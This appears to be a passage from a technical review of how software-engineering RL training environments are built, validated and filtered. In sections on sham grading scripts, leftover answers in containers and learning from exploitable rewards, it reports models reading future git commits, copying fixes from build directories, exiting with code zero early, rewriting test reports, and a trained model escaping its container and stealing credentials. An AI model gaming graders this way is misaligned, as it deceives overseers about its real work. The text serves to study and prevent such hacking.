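The V2 criterion is much stricter than the SWE-Universe one. Suppose a fix should make twelve tests pass, but one of them needs a package that the agent forgot to install. The environment fails the V2 comparison even though the other eleven tests work. A SWE-Universe script that ran only those eleven would succeed, because it needs just one difference in results between the buggy and the fixed code.

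Two models appear in both evaluations, and both teams built their agents on mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20.3% at one attempt in the V2 test and 54.1% in the SWE-Universe test. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored between 25.8% and 27.1% in the V2 test and 48.8% in the SWE-Universe test, so the order of the two models is also reversed. The scoring rule explains only part of the gap, because some of it must come from the tasks and from the feedback that the SWE-Universe agent receives during an attempt.

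RepoLaunch's success rate depends on how success is defined, even within a single set of runs. The system built 120 of the 152 projects, a success rate of 79%. When Li and colleagues also required it to extract the correct fail-to-pass tests, it succeeded on 98, or 64% of the 152.

Li and colleagues list a success rate of 79% for RepoLaunch and 20% to 30% for SWE-rebench. The SWE-rebench figure seems to come from its full runs, which covered thousands of repositories of very mixed quality. The RepoLaunch figure comes from 42 Python tasks in well-known projects that people had already managed to install. The team also ran other systems on the same tasks, which gives a fairer comparison. RepoLaunch built 33 of the 42 Python projects, and Repo2Run, an earlier agent that handles only Python, built 25.

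The ranking of languages is uncertain for the same reason. C and C++ have the worst results in most of the SWE-Universe comparisons, but in its run on GitHub issues, RepoLaunch built 82.4% of C and C++ projects, a higher share than for Java, Go or Rust. The difference could be due to RepoLaunch's restriction to repositories with more than 1,000 stars, or to the written instructions its agents receive for each language's common test tools.

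### How many tasks share one setup

Installing a project separately for every task repeats a lot of work, since pull requests from the same month usually need the same packages. Pipelines therefore reuse setups, but they differ in how many tasks share each one.

SWE-Universe builds a separate environment for each pull request. This matches the repository snapshot most closely, and a failed build loses only one task. But the agent solves nearly the same installation problem about 15 times for an average repository, and two tasks from one project can have quite different test scripts.

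The first SWE-rebench uses one environment for all tasks from the same version of a project. Badertdinov and colleagues build it from the newest commit in the group because developers usually keep dependencies compatible within a minor version and because later commits often fix installation problems. About 95% of the tasks have a version label, and each of the others gets its own environment. The method works less well for projects that rarely label their versions, where one group may cover years of changes.

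V2 goes furthest, using a single recipe per repository, which comes from the latest task there. The pipeline still builds a separate image for each task, so the tasks share only the list of commands. This made it easy to add tasks from pull requests without a linked issue, because their repositories already had a working recipe.

However, a single failed attempt loses every candidate in the repository. The recipe may also fail on older snapshots. The V2 tasks date from 2014 to 2025, and commands that install a project's 2025 version are unlikely to work on its 2014 version, so the collection probably contains too few old tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest trying several snapshots per repository, which would help with both problems.

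A compromise is to reuse the setup of the nearest pull request, as the Scale-SWE pipeline does. Neighbouring snapshots differ little, so the commands should usually still work. But the reused setup can miss a dependency that the project added in between, and any mistake in it carries over to the tasks that reuse it.

A shared setup that fits a snapshot badly can remove tests from a task without causing the task to be rejected. Suppose a recipe lacks a package that a third of an old snapshot's tests need. Those tests fail both on $C+T$ and on $C+T+\delta$, so they enter neither $F$ nor $P$. If at least one other test goes from failing to passing, the task is kept with a third of its checks missing, and an agent's patch can break the code those tests cover and still earn the reward.

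### Projects that do not fit in one container

Besides the right packages, a web application may need a running database, and other programs call an online service that requires a personal access key. V2's single-container limit excludes many projects that depend on a separate database.

Li and colleagues studied why RepoLaunch failed. They defined categories of failure by reading 100 failed builds and 100 failures from the later stage that extracts test results. A language model then sorted the rest, so the percentages below are approximate. A missing database or container service caused 9.9% of the build failures in C#, 8.6% in Go and none in C and C++. Missing access keys accounted for less than 5% in every language.

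Time and memory limits were a bigger obstacle, causing 61% of the failed builds in C and C++ and 37% in Go. Each command could run for at most 30 minutes. The team thinks most of these projects would build with higher limits. If so, C and C++ are difficult partly because large programs take long to compile. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common problem was that the agent could not work out how to run the tests. In every language, when a project built but the later stage failed, the most common cause was that the agent could not write a correct log parser.

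Containers probably lack a needed database more often than the small share of database failures suggests. RepoLaunch accepts a build when most of the tests pass, and the V2 agent may write a recipe even if some tests fail. A web application can pass both checks without a database because many of its tests do not use one. The tests that do use it fail both before and after the fix, so they are dropped from the task, and a bug in how the program stores its data will rarely have a fail-to-pass test.

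## Checking that passing the tests means fixing the problem

Even when a project's tests run in the container, they may not distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. Pipelines check this by running the tests before and after applying the developers' fix. The check removes many useless tasks, but a task that passes it can still reward an agent that fixed nothing or reject one that fixed the bug.

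### Running the tests twice

Both runs use the base commit with the test patch applied. The second also includes the solution patch, which is the only intended difference between them.

For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues accept a task only if the tests from the test patch meet three conditions:

1. At least one test fails before the solution patch.
2. Every test that failed before the solution patch passes after it.
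3. Every test that passed before the solution patch still passes after it.

The table gives an invented example. A library for handling dates has five tests in one file, and three pull requests each edit that file and the library's code. Pull request A fixes a bug that made the library accept 30 February. Pull request B makes the library faster without changing its results. Pull request C fixes the same bug as A, but by rejecting every February date after the 28th.

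| Test (invented) | A: before → after | B: before → after | C: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30 February | fail → pass | pass → pass | fail → pass |
| Accepts 29 February in a leap year | pass → pass | pass → pass | pass → fail |
| Reads a date with slashes | pass → pass | pass → pass | pass → pass |
| Reads a time zone | pass → pass | pass → pass | pass → pass |
| Rejects an empty string | pass → pass | pass → pass | pass → pass |
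| Verdict | Accepted | Rejected: no fail-to-pass test | Rejected: regression |

A has one fail-to-pass test and four pass-to-pass tests. B fails the first condition, and C fails the third because the fix breaks something that used to work. Developers rarely merge a change that fails their own tests, so a result like C's may well come from a faulty environment.

The second condition is strict enough that one failing test can rule out a task. Suppose the time zone test needs an internet connection and fails in both of A's runs. SWE-rebench would then reject A, even though the test for 30 February works. Under SWE-bench's definitions, the time zone test would enter neither $F$ nor $P$, and the task would be kept.

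For V2, the only condition Badertdinov and colleagues state at this stage is that a task must have at least one fail-to-pass test. Under that rule, C would also be kept. Its leap-year test would be in neither list, so an agent could break leap-year handling, as the developers did, and still get the reward. The looser rule makes sense for V2 because it runs every test in the project, and large projects often have a few tests that never pass. The stricter conditions would throw out every task from those projects.

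### Which tests to run

The first SWE-rebench runs only the tests that the test patch covers. This is quick and keeps failures in unrelated parts of the project from affecting the result, but it also misses any damage the agent does there. If the date library had calendar export tests in another file, an agent could fix the February bug, break calendar export and still pass.

Badertdinov and colleagues chose the full suite for V2 because it gives better coverage and helps detect side effects. The full suite takes more computing time, though. A pipeline runs it twice to validate a task, but a training run may grade hundreds of attempts, each of which needs another run of the required tests. A longer list of required tests also makes a correct patch more likely to fail by accident.

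### Turning test output into a verdict

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, zero means success and anything else means failure, and test tools such as pytest, Maven and npm follow this convention. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, use the exit code to avoid writing a log parser for each project. Their pipeline adds two lines after the test command, which save the exit code and print it with a fixed marker:

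`OMNIGRIL_EXIT_CODE=0`

The grading script then only has to find this line. To test the method, Guo and colleagues read the output of 2,085 test runs from 12 projects in four languages and labeled each as a pass or a fail. The exit code matched their labels every time.

This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the readers gave only one verdict per run, which is the same information an exit code provides. The environments had also passed an earlier check in which all the relevant tests succeeded with the developers' fix in place. In a project where one old test always fails, the exit code is nonzero both before and after the fix, so it can't show whether the fix worked.

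The team then used exit codes for the double run and accepted a task if the exit code changed from nonzero to zero. They tried this on 1,030 tasks, some of which shared an issue because three models had built environments for the same 671 issues. The rule accepted 778 tasks, including all 718 that the team had judged valid by hand. The other 60 were accepted by mistake, so the rule's precision was 92%.

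All 60 mistakes had the same cause, which Guo and colleagues call "error2pass". In a task from the Python library attrs, the test file imports a function named `to_bool` that the fix introduces. The import fails on the old code, and pytest stops before running any tests. With the fix, all 21 tests run and pass. The exit code changes from nonzero to zero, but the first run doesn't show how the old code behaves. Guo and colleagues recommend removing such tasks, partly because an agent can't know which function name the hidden tests use.

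A log parser doesn't automatically solve this problem. None of the 21 tests appears in the first log, so a pipeline that counts missing tests as failures would put all 21 in the fail-to-pass list, including any that check old behaviour.

An exit code of zero can also mislead, since a command may succeed without running the intended tests. Go's test command, for instance, reports success when no test matches the requested name. If the old code doesn't compile and the fixed code does, the exit code then changes from nonzero to zero even though no test ran. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team, rejects exit codes for this kind of reason. The team's pipeline reads the test tool's structured results and accepts an environment only if the tool finds more than 90% of the expected tests and repeated runs give the same results.

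V2 uses a model to write log parsers that mark each test as pass, fail or error. The model writes a repository's first parser from the log of a task whose tests ran without infrastructure errors, and the pipeline then applies that parser to the repository's other tasks.

A parser that finds nothing in a log is easy to spot, but one that misreads test names is harder to catch. Suppose a test tool prints `test_leap_year (0.03s)` and the parser treats the whole line as the test's name. In the next run the test takes 0.04 seconds, so the parser records a different name. The grading script then treats a required test as missing and rejects a correct patch.

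Structured reports, which V2 uses where it can, avoid most of these problems. Many test tools can write their results in a format called JUnit XML, which began with a Java testing tool and is now common in other languages. Each test has its own entry with separate fields for the name and the running time:

`<testcase classname="test_dates" name="test_leap_year" time="0.03"/>`

If the test fails, the entry contains a further element with the error message. One short program can read such reports from many projects.

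In compiled languages, grading an agent's patch also requires rebuilding the program before running the tests. Otherwise, the tests could run on a program compiled from the unfixed code, and a correct patch would fail. If the container still held a program compiled from the developers' fix, even an empty patch would pass.

### Tests that give different results on the same code

Developers call a test flaky if its result can change when the code hasn't. The result may depend on timing, the order of the tests, today's date or a website that is sometimes down. If a flaky test fails by chance in the first of the two runs and passes in the second, it looks like a fail-to-pass test. If it passes by chance in both, it becomes a pass-to-pass test and may later fail by chance, causing a correct patch to be rejected.

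A simple calculation shows how much repeated runs help. Suppose a test has nothing to do with the fix and fails in any given run with probability $q$, independently of the other runs. If the pipeline runs each version of the code $k$ times and wants the same result every time, the test enters the two lists with these probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{enters } F) = q^k(1-q)^k \qquad \Pr(\text{enters } P) = (1-q)^{2k}$$

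| Chance of failing in one run ($q$) | Runs per version ($k$) | Enters $F$ by mistake | Enters $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9% | 81% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.07% | 53% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 98% |
| 1% | 3 | under 0.001% | 94% |

Running the tests three times on each version almost eliminates false fail-to-pass tests, but is much less effective at removing flaky tests from the pass-to-pass list. Of the tests that fail in 1% of runs, 94% stay on that list. Ten such tests in one task would cause about 10% of correct patches to fail.

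Even very rare chance failures become a problem when the list of required tests is long. If each test fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch passes a list of 52 tests 99.5% of the time, but a list of 10,000 only 37% of the time. Repeating runs, or leaving out tests that have little to do with the changed code, is therefore more useful when a pipeline runs the full suite. For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues describe running each version once, and a language model adds labels that warn of flaky tests and external dependencies.

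The teams behind these pipelines don't seem to have published a failure rate for individual flaky tests, but the KwaiKAT team measured faults across the whole system that runs the containers. In an audit of early training runs, about 16% of trajectories contained at least one fault that the model hadn't caused. One bug gave some grading scripts the wrong environment variables, which corrupted the results for 6% to 7% of samples. Timeouts from overloaded disks invalidated a similar share of attempts.

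The team first blamed the learning algorithm for its slow progress and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After repairs to the system, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training runs collapsed about a tenth as often. Repeated runs might not have caught the environment-variable bug, because a wrong setting can produce the same wrong result every time.

Some faults are easy to recognise and exclude from training. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ignores an attempt if its container failed to start. Otherwise, the model would get a reward of zero for a failure that had nothing to do with its actions.

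### Grading scripts that never run the code

A grading script written by a language model can satisfy the double run without testing how the code behaves. Suppose the developers fixed the February bug by adding the line `if day > days_in_month:`. A script could search the source file for that text and return zero if the text is there. The script would fail on the old code and succeed on the new code, as the pipeline requires. But it would reject a correct fix that was worded differently, and it would accept unfixed code with that line in a comment.

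SWE-Universe describes three representative scripts written by its building agent. The first runs the developers' own tests for a JavaScript project. The second creates stand-in objects for a Python project and runs the faulty part of the code on them. The third uses `grep` to search for certain code structures in a Scala project. The pipeline accepts the first two and rejects the third.

To find such sham scripts, a language model reads each script the agent submits and looks for signs that it inspects the source text instead of running a build or a test. If the model flags a script, the attempt fails and the agent has to write a new script. Because this happens while the agent is still working on the project, the pipeline doesn't have to discard the whole environment at the end.

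The table shows how much this changes the results for five of the nine models that Chen and colleagues compared on 320 pull requests. The first column of figures counts every script that fails on the buggy code and succeeds on the fixed code. The second counts only those that also get past the detector.

| Model | All scripts (%) | Without shams (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 10.0 |
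| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 7.2 |
| The team's trained Qwen model | 82.5 | 78.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 69.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6 | 48.8 | 6.9 |

Without the detector, Claude Sonnet 4 would look like the best builder, although 32 of its 274 apparent successes were shams. The trained Qwen model learned from successful attempts that contained no shams, which probably explains why relatively few of its apparent successes, about one in twenty, were shams. Even at that rate, a collection of 700,000 tasks would contain more than 30,000 worthless ones if nobody checked the scripts.

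The detector can also make mistakes. In the production pipeline, the same Qwen model writes the scripts and acts as the detector, so if it fails to recognize some kind of sham, it may both write such scripts and approve them.

A script can also run real tests that have little to do with the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 400 rewarded attempts, each at a different Python task from SWE-rebench V2. Of the 384 attempts with a clear verdict, the audit flagged 9, or 2.3%. Two of the 9 came from tasks whose fail-to-pass tests cover only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignores the issue can get the full reward.

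The 2.3% rate describes attempts that had already earned a reward, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent could exploit if it tried. The same audit examined this for SWE-bench Pro V2, an evaluation benchmark, and found patches that cheat the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table with the 16 queries from the tests. Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find shortcuts like this, so the eventual rate could be well above 2.3%.

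### Answers left in the container

When a pipeline copies a repository and switches to the base commit, Git changes the visible files but keeps the later commits, which may include the fix, in a hidden directory. An agent that looks through the project's history can then copy the developers' solution and pass every test.

The official SWE-bench images had this flaw, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. When the team trained the open model Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in uncleaned images, the model tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits. The team counted telltale commands in the trajectories, which shows how often the model tried this but not how often it succeeded. The team applied SWE-bench's official fix to its own training images.

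Other teams differ in how much history they remove. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a later model in the same series, describes images that keep the history only up to the base commit, so the agent can still look up why someone wrote a line of code, as a human programmer would. The KwaiKAT team removes all of the history, which is simpler and safer but denies the agent that information.

Answers can also remain outside the history. If a pipeline builds the project with the solution patch applied, for example during validation, the compiled files may contain the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports one case in which a model copied a finished implementation from a build directory and another in which the model recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory. The team now removes build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source directories, along with the history that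 reveals the answer. It also restores protected test files before grading so that an agent can't improve its score by editing them.

Song and colleagues leave the history in place but block two Git commands that display it. An agent that tries either command gets a message to use something else. To measure the effect, they lifted the block and tested their models again on SWE-bench Verified. The resolve rate fell from 57.8% to 57.0% for the fine-tuned model and from 61.4% to 58.4% for the version with additional reinforcement learning. In the attempts where the models looked for the answer, they succeeded about 57% of the time, close to their overall rate.

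Song and colleagues think their models were bad at cheating because the block had kept them from practising it during training. This seems plausible, but the experiment only measures how a model trained with the block behaves without it. A model that trained for weeks with the answers in reach might become much better at finding them.

Blocking two commands also leaves other routes open. In one case from *MiMo-V2.6*, a model working on the plotting library matplotlib decided to download the current version and read the relevant file there. Cleaning the container doesn't prevent this. Song and colleagues keep the network connection because agents need it to install packages, and a package server may also offer the project's later releases. The MiMo team therefore screens tasks for weaknesses and audits attempts throughout training. It also trains the model on examples where the model recognises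 that it has started to cheat and returns to the task.

### What models learn from rewards they can exploit

A task with a loophole wastes computing time and may also teach the model to look for loopholes elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the design with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team told the models about certain cheats, either in the prompt or through artificial documents added to the training data, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The team used six evaluations to test for wider misbehaviour. The design is limited because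 the models didn't have to discover the cheats themselves, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have the model's weights or training details.

The reproduction used three cheats against the grading methods described above. A program could end with exit code zero before the tests had checked anything, return an object that compares as equal to every expected answer, or change the test tool's report so that failures appear as passes. The last cheat would also work against a log parser. When the prompt described the cheats but prohibited them, all four open models still learned to use them in most settings.

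The wider effects were much less consistent. In one run, a small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one evaluation, but its combined score across all evaluations was 12.8%. A comparison model trained without working cheats also drifted towards misbehaviour, so cheating may not explain the whole score.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026), a larger study from Anthropic, trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its container, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Where there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared to behave well, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the problem. Qi and colleagues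 tentatively conclude that cheating during training is a plausible cause of recent real incidents. The experiment used only environments with known loopholes, so it doesn't show what happens when a small percentage of tasks in a large training set are flawed.

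## Matching the problem statement to the tests

A task can be unfair even if it installs cleanly and its tests fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code. The developers' fix passes because they wrote the tests to go with it. An agent has only the issue, and the two validation runs don't show whether a competent programmer could work out from the issue what the tests require.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a clear example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that part of the library accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, and ended the report by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer might respond by making the argument work, deleting it, or explaining that the behaviour is intentional. After discussing the question in the pull request, the maintainers instead kept the argument and added a warning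 that it has no effect and will be removed in a later version.

The fail-to-pass test checks that the code emits that warning and that its text matches the maintainers' wording. An agent would have to guess that the maintainers wanted a warning, along with two sentences of text and two version numbers. The task still passes validation because the warning is absent before the fix and present after it.

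### Four mismatches and their effect on the reward

The table returns to the invented date library, where a correct fix makes the library reject impossible dates such as 30 February.

| Defect | Invented example | Patches that get the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vague issue | The whole report is "Dates don't work properly." | Sensible fixes for a different date problem fail |
| Unstated name | The test expects an error called `InvalidDayError`, which the issue doesn't mention | Correct fixes that raise a different error fail |
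| Weak test | The test tries only 30 February | A patch that rejects this one date but still accepts 31 April passes |
| Closed link | The issue refers to a forum thread for the expected behaviour, and the agent has no internet access | Sensible guesses about the behaviour fail |

A little algebra shows what these defects do to training. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent writes a patch the maintainers would accept as a fix. Let $a$ be the probability that such a patch passes the tests, and $b$ the probability that an unacceptable patch passes. With the usual reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is

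$$ca + (1-c)b = b + c(a-b).$$

In an ideal task, $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the reward equals the agent's real success rate. Vague issues, unstated names and closed links lower $a$, and weak tests raise $b$. Either change shrinks $a-b$, the rate at which the reward rises with the real success rate. In the scikit-learn task, $a$ is close to zero, so better programming barely raises the reward.

An occasional success on such a task can do more harm than constant failure. If a model's earlier training data included the fixed version of scikit-learn, the model might reproduce the warning from memory, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for recalling the project. Weak tests simply reward incomplete fixes.

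An agent needs a link in an issue only if the link leads to information the agent can't find elsewhere. The scikit-learn issue contains two links, but both lead to lines of the library's own code, which the agent already has in the container. If the agent has internet access, a link can also reveal too much, because the linked page may discuss the finished fix.

### What human reviewers found in SWE-bench

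OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to monitor how well its models could work autonomously, and its staff suspected that some tasks were impossible. The company hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Candidates first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled carefully.

Three developers scored each task from 0 to 3 on how well the issue specified the problem and, separately, on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant the task was unsuitable. The developers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other serious problem in a free-text field.

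For each score, OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings. By this measure, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. These percentages imply that at least 31% of the tasks had both defects, so at least four in five tasks with an underspecified issue also had tests that might reject a valid solution. That makes sense, because the less an issue specifies, the more likely the tests are to depend on something it left out.

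OpenAI discarded a task if any one of its three reviewers objected to it, and acknowledges that this filter was probably too strict. If only one reviewer had objected to each of the 38% of issues flagged as underspecified, the average reviewer would have objected to about 13% of issues. The share of issues that are truly too underspecified to solve could therefore be well below 38%.

Still, the filter appears to have removed impossible tasks. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, partly because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks. But the success rates of several agents also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed such tasks at every level of difficulty.

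OpenAI didn't ask the reviewers to rate how many wrong patches the tests would let through, though reviewers could use the free-text field to mention tests that were easy to cheat. Pipelines that learn from these labels therefore have no rating of weak tests to learn from.

### Training a model to replace the reviewers

Three expert reviews per task would be very expensive for a collection of 21,336 tasks. For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on OpenAI's labels. The model reads the issue, the solution patch and the test patch, and predicts the answer to one of three questions: whether the issue is clear, whether the tests are sound, or whether the fix takes more than an hour. The team tested it on 413 held-back examples for each question.

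The accuracy figures need a baseline, so the table includes "constant answer", the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common answer. The last column gives the recall, the share of the cases in the first column that the fine-tuned model found.

| Case to find | Frequency | Constant answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear issue | 84 of 413 | 80% | 80% | 79% | 20% |
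| Flawed tests | 180 of 413 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 42% |
| Fix takes over an hour | 100 of 413 | 76% | 68% | 81% | 71% |

The fine-tuned model's 79% accuracy on issue clarity is no better than labeling every issue "clear". It found about 17 of the 84 unclear issues and wrongly flagged about 19 clear ones. Fine-tuning did help with detecting flawed tests, raising recall from 12% to 42%.

Removing every task that this model flags would improve the collection only a little. In the test examples, the share of unclear issues would fall from 20% to about 18%, and the share of flawed tests from 44% to about 34%. The team keeps the tasks and stores the predictions with them, so users can decide for themselves. "Flawed" here means that the tests might reject a valid solution, so a good score doesn't show that the tests would catch a wrong one.

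Unstated names of new functions are easier to find, because a test that needs a new function usually fails on the old code with an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, as in the attrs task with `to_bool`. SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with a setting that hides these messages. Badertdinov and colleagues turned the messages back on and recorded such errors with each task. They exclude the affected tasks from their evaluation benchmark but keep them in the training set, because an issue can be about a broken import. A test can also fairly require a new function if the issue names it.

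Chen and colleagues found ambiguous task descriptions in their data for SWE-Universe, along with containers that didn't meet the stated requirements and tests that didn't match the descriptions. They built a judge that can examine the container and test scripts as well as the description. It was right on 78.72% of a set of tasks that people had labelled for quality. The SWE-rebench results show that a judge with this kind of accuracy can still be very poor at detecting bad tasks, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether this one is. The judge rated SWE-Universe as equal in quality to SWE-rebench, which has one thirty-eighth as many tasks. This comparison tells us little about the absolute quality of either dataset, since the judge may overlook the same defects in both.

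### What a cautious judge lets through

For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues tested general models as judges of issue clarity, using the same 1,699 tasks and the worst of the three human scores. They varied the instructions, the model and how they combined models. The most cautious combination, which required gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to agree, had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.06.

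Precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that are right. The meaning of both numbers therefore depends on whether "positive" stands for a clear issue or an underspecified one. If it stood for a clear issue, the judge would approve very few tasks and most of its approvals would be sound. If it stood for an underspecified issue, the judge would hardly ever object. The team doesn't state which it is, but the reported accuracy of 0.64 settles the matter. Let $\pi$ be the share of tasks in the positive class, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall. Then

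$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi(1-r) - \pi r\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The first subtracted term counts the positive cases that the judge misses, and the second counts its false alarms. Underspecified issues make up 38.3% of the tasks, so if they are the positive class, $\pi=0.383$ and the formula gives 0.64. If clear issues were the positive class, $\pi$ would be 0.617 and the result would be 0.41. The figures for a single model and for the average of three models also fit only if underspecified issues are the positive class. The consensus therefore flags only 6% of the underspecified issues.

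The next table applies the published precision and recall to all 1,699 tasks, of which about 651 are underspecified. The counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Clear issues lost | Underspecified issues kept | Underspecified share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0 | 651 | 38% |
| Consensus of three models | 0.88 | 0.06 | 5 | 612 | 37% |
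| One model, with the patches in view | 0.83 | 0.10 | 13 | 586 | 36% |
| One model, original SWE-rebench instructions | 0.76 | 0.22 | 45 | 508 | 34% |
| Average of three models | 0.73 | 0.31 | 75 | 449 | 32% |
| One model, instructions rewritten by GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 134 | 390 | 30% |

A filter with high precision discards few good tasks, which preserves the size of the collection. But high precision does little to improve the quality of the reward, because even the most sensitive judge in the table keeps well over half of the underspecified issues. Using a more capable model doesn't solve the problem either. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 0.16 and GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.18, both below the 0.24 of the much smaller gpt-oss-120b.

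Showing the judge the solution made it more lenient. With the same model and otherwise similar instructions, recall fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when the prompt included both patches. The reason may be that a vague report is easier to understand when the answer is already known. Some apparent misses may also be reasonable disagreements, since one critical reviewer out of three was enough to count an issue as underspecified.

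The V2 pipeline keeps a task only if all three judges find the issue adequate, rather than using the consensus rule from the table. This catches at least as many underspecified issues as the most sensitive judge would alone, but it also raises more false alarms. In the full run, the issue filter removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks, or 20%, whereas the consensus rule would have flagged under 3% of the SWE-bench tasks. The difference suggests that V2's filter is considerably more sensitive, although V2's issues may also be vaguer than SWE-bench's. The team hasn't published precision and recall for this exact setup, in which each judge sees the patches and any one of them can reject the task.

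### Seven models on 300 tasks

Another way to look for bad tasks is to run capable agents on the tasks and study their failures. Badertdinov and colleagues did this with seven models and 300 random V2 tasks, 60 each in Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Scala. Every model attempted every task three times, for 6,300 attempts in all.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average single-attempt success rate of 25.2%. It solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, had a single-attempt rate of 8.8%. Claude's rate varied by programming language, from 36.1% in Python to 15.0% in Go.

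Claude's Python results are especially lopsided. It solved 22 of the 60 tasks at least once, and 65 of its 66 attempts at those tasks succeeded. All 114 attempts at the other 38 tasks failed. This pattern could mean that those 38 tasks can't be solved from the issue, or that they were too hard for the model. Flaky tests probably explain few of the failures, because the team validates each task three times and keeps only tasks with the same test results every time, according to the conference version of the V2 paper.

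To separate hard tasks from bad ones, the team read the trajectories and found three recurring problems:

- Some models fixed the reported bug but broke something elsewhere, and a pass-to-pass test failed. Badertdinov and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a defect, since an agent should learn not to break working code.
- Some tests expected particular names or other details that the issue didn't mention. A model that did exactly what the issue asked for still failed.
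- Some issues relied on outside pages, such as design documents or other GitHub issues, that an agent might be unable to open. The pages could also change or require a password.

Stronger models have appeared since this study and would presumably solve more of the hard tasks. Skill helps much less when the tests require a name that the problem statement omits. A better programmer may guess the name from the project's conventions, but often several names would fit equally well.

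### Interface hints and warning labels

The first of V2's two remedies is an interface hint. A language model reads both patches and lists the new or substantially changed functions and classes that the new tests call, with each one's name, inputs and outputs, and a short description. Dataset users can add this list to the problem statement, so the agent learns, for instance, that the tests expect a function called `to_bool`, without seeing how the developers wrote it.

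The hints cover only part of the problem. The model's instructions exclude constants and small configuration values, and they don't require the wording of messages. In the scikit-learn example, the maintainers added no new function, so even with a hint the agent would have to guess the warning's wording. Hints also reveal part of the design, so an agent that always receives the right function names gets less practice in choosing where new code belongs.

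The second remedy is a set of labels, of which the mark for inline tests is one. The labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, marks each task as clean (code A) or assigns a code for its main defect:

| Code | Defect |
|---|---|
| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of unrelated tests |
| B2 | The tests expect names or signatures that the issue doesn't give |
| B3 | Essential information is available only through a link |
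| B4 | The issue lacks the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the bug |
| B5 | The tests may need unrelated changes from the same pull request |
| B6 | The task needs specialist knowledge that the repository doesn't contain |
| B7 | The solution patch contains inline tests |

None of the seven codes covers tests that accept a wrong fix. The labels mainly flag tasks where good patches get no reward, so a user who keeps only A tasks may still have many with weak tests.

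To check the labels, the team compared A tasks with B tasks that had a similar mix of languages and similar numbers of changed files and lines. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | A, one attempt | A, three attempts | B, one attempt | B, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28 | 34 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 26 | 34 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 28 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 4 |
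| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 26 | 4 | 6 |

The labels are clearly informative, because every model did far better on the A tasks. But the sample was only 60 tasks, and matching by patch size doesn't rule out other differences in difficulty. Even on the A tasks, no model solved more than 28% in one attempt, so either most of them are hard or the labels miss many defects, and both are plausible. The labelling model was the weakest of the seven at solving the tasks, and in the earlier tests it missed most underspecified issues.

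Badertdinov and colleagues suggest starting training on A tasks and adding noisier ones later. Tasks with external links could go to agents that can browse the web. For B1 tasks, they recommend adjusting the reward, for example by giving partial credit. These suggestions are untested, as the team trained no agents on V2 with reinforcement learning and left the comparison of filtered and unfiltered training for future work. The A tasks are easier to solve, but we don't know whether training only on them produces a better model.

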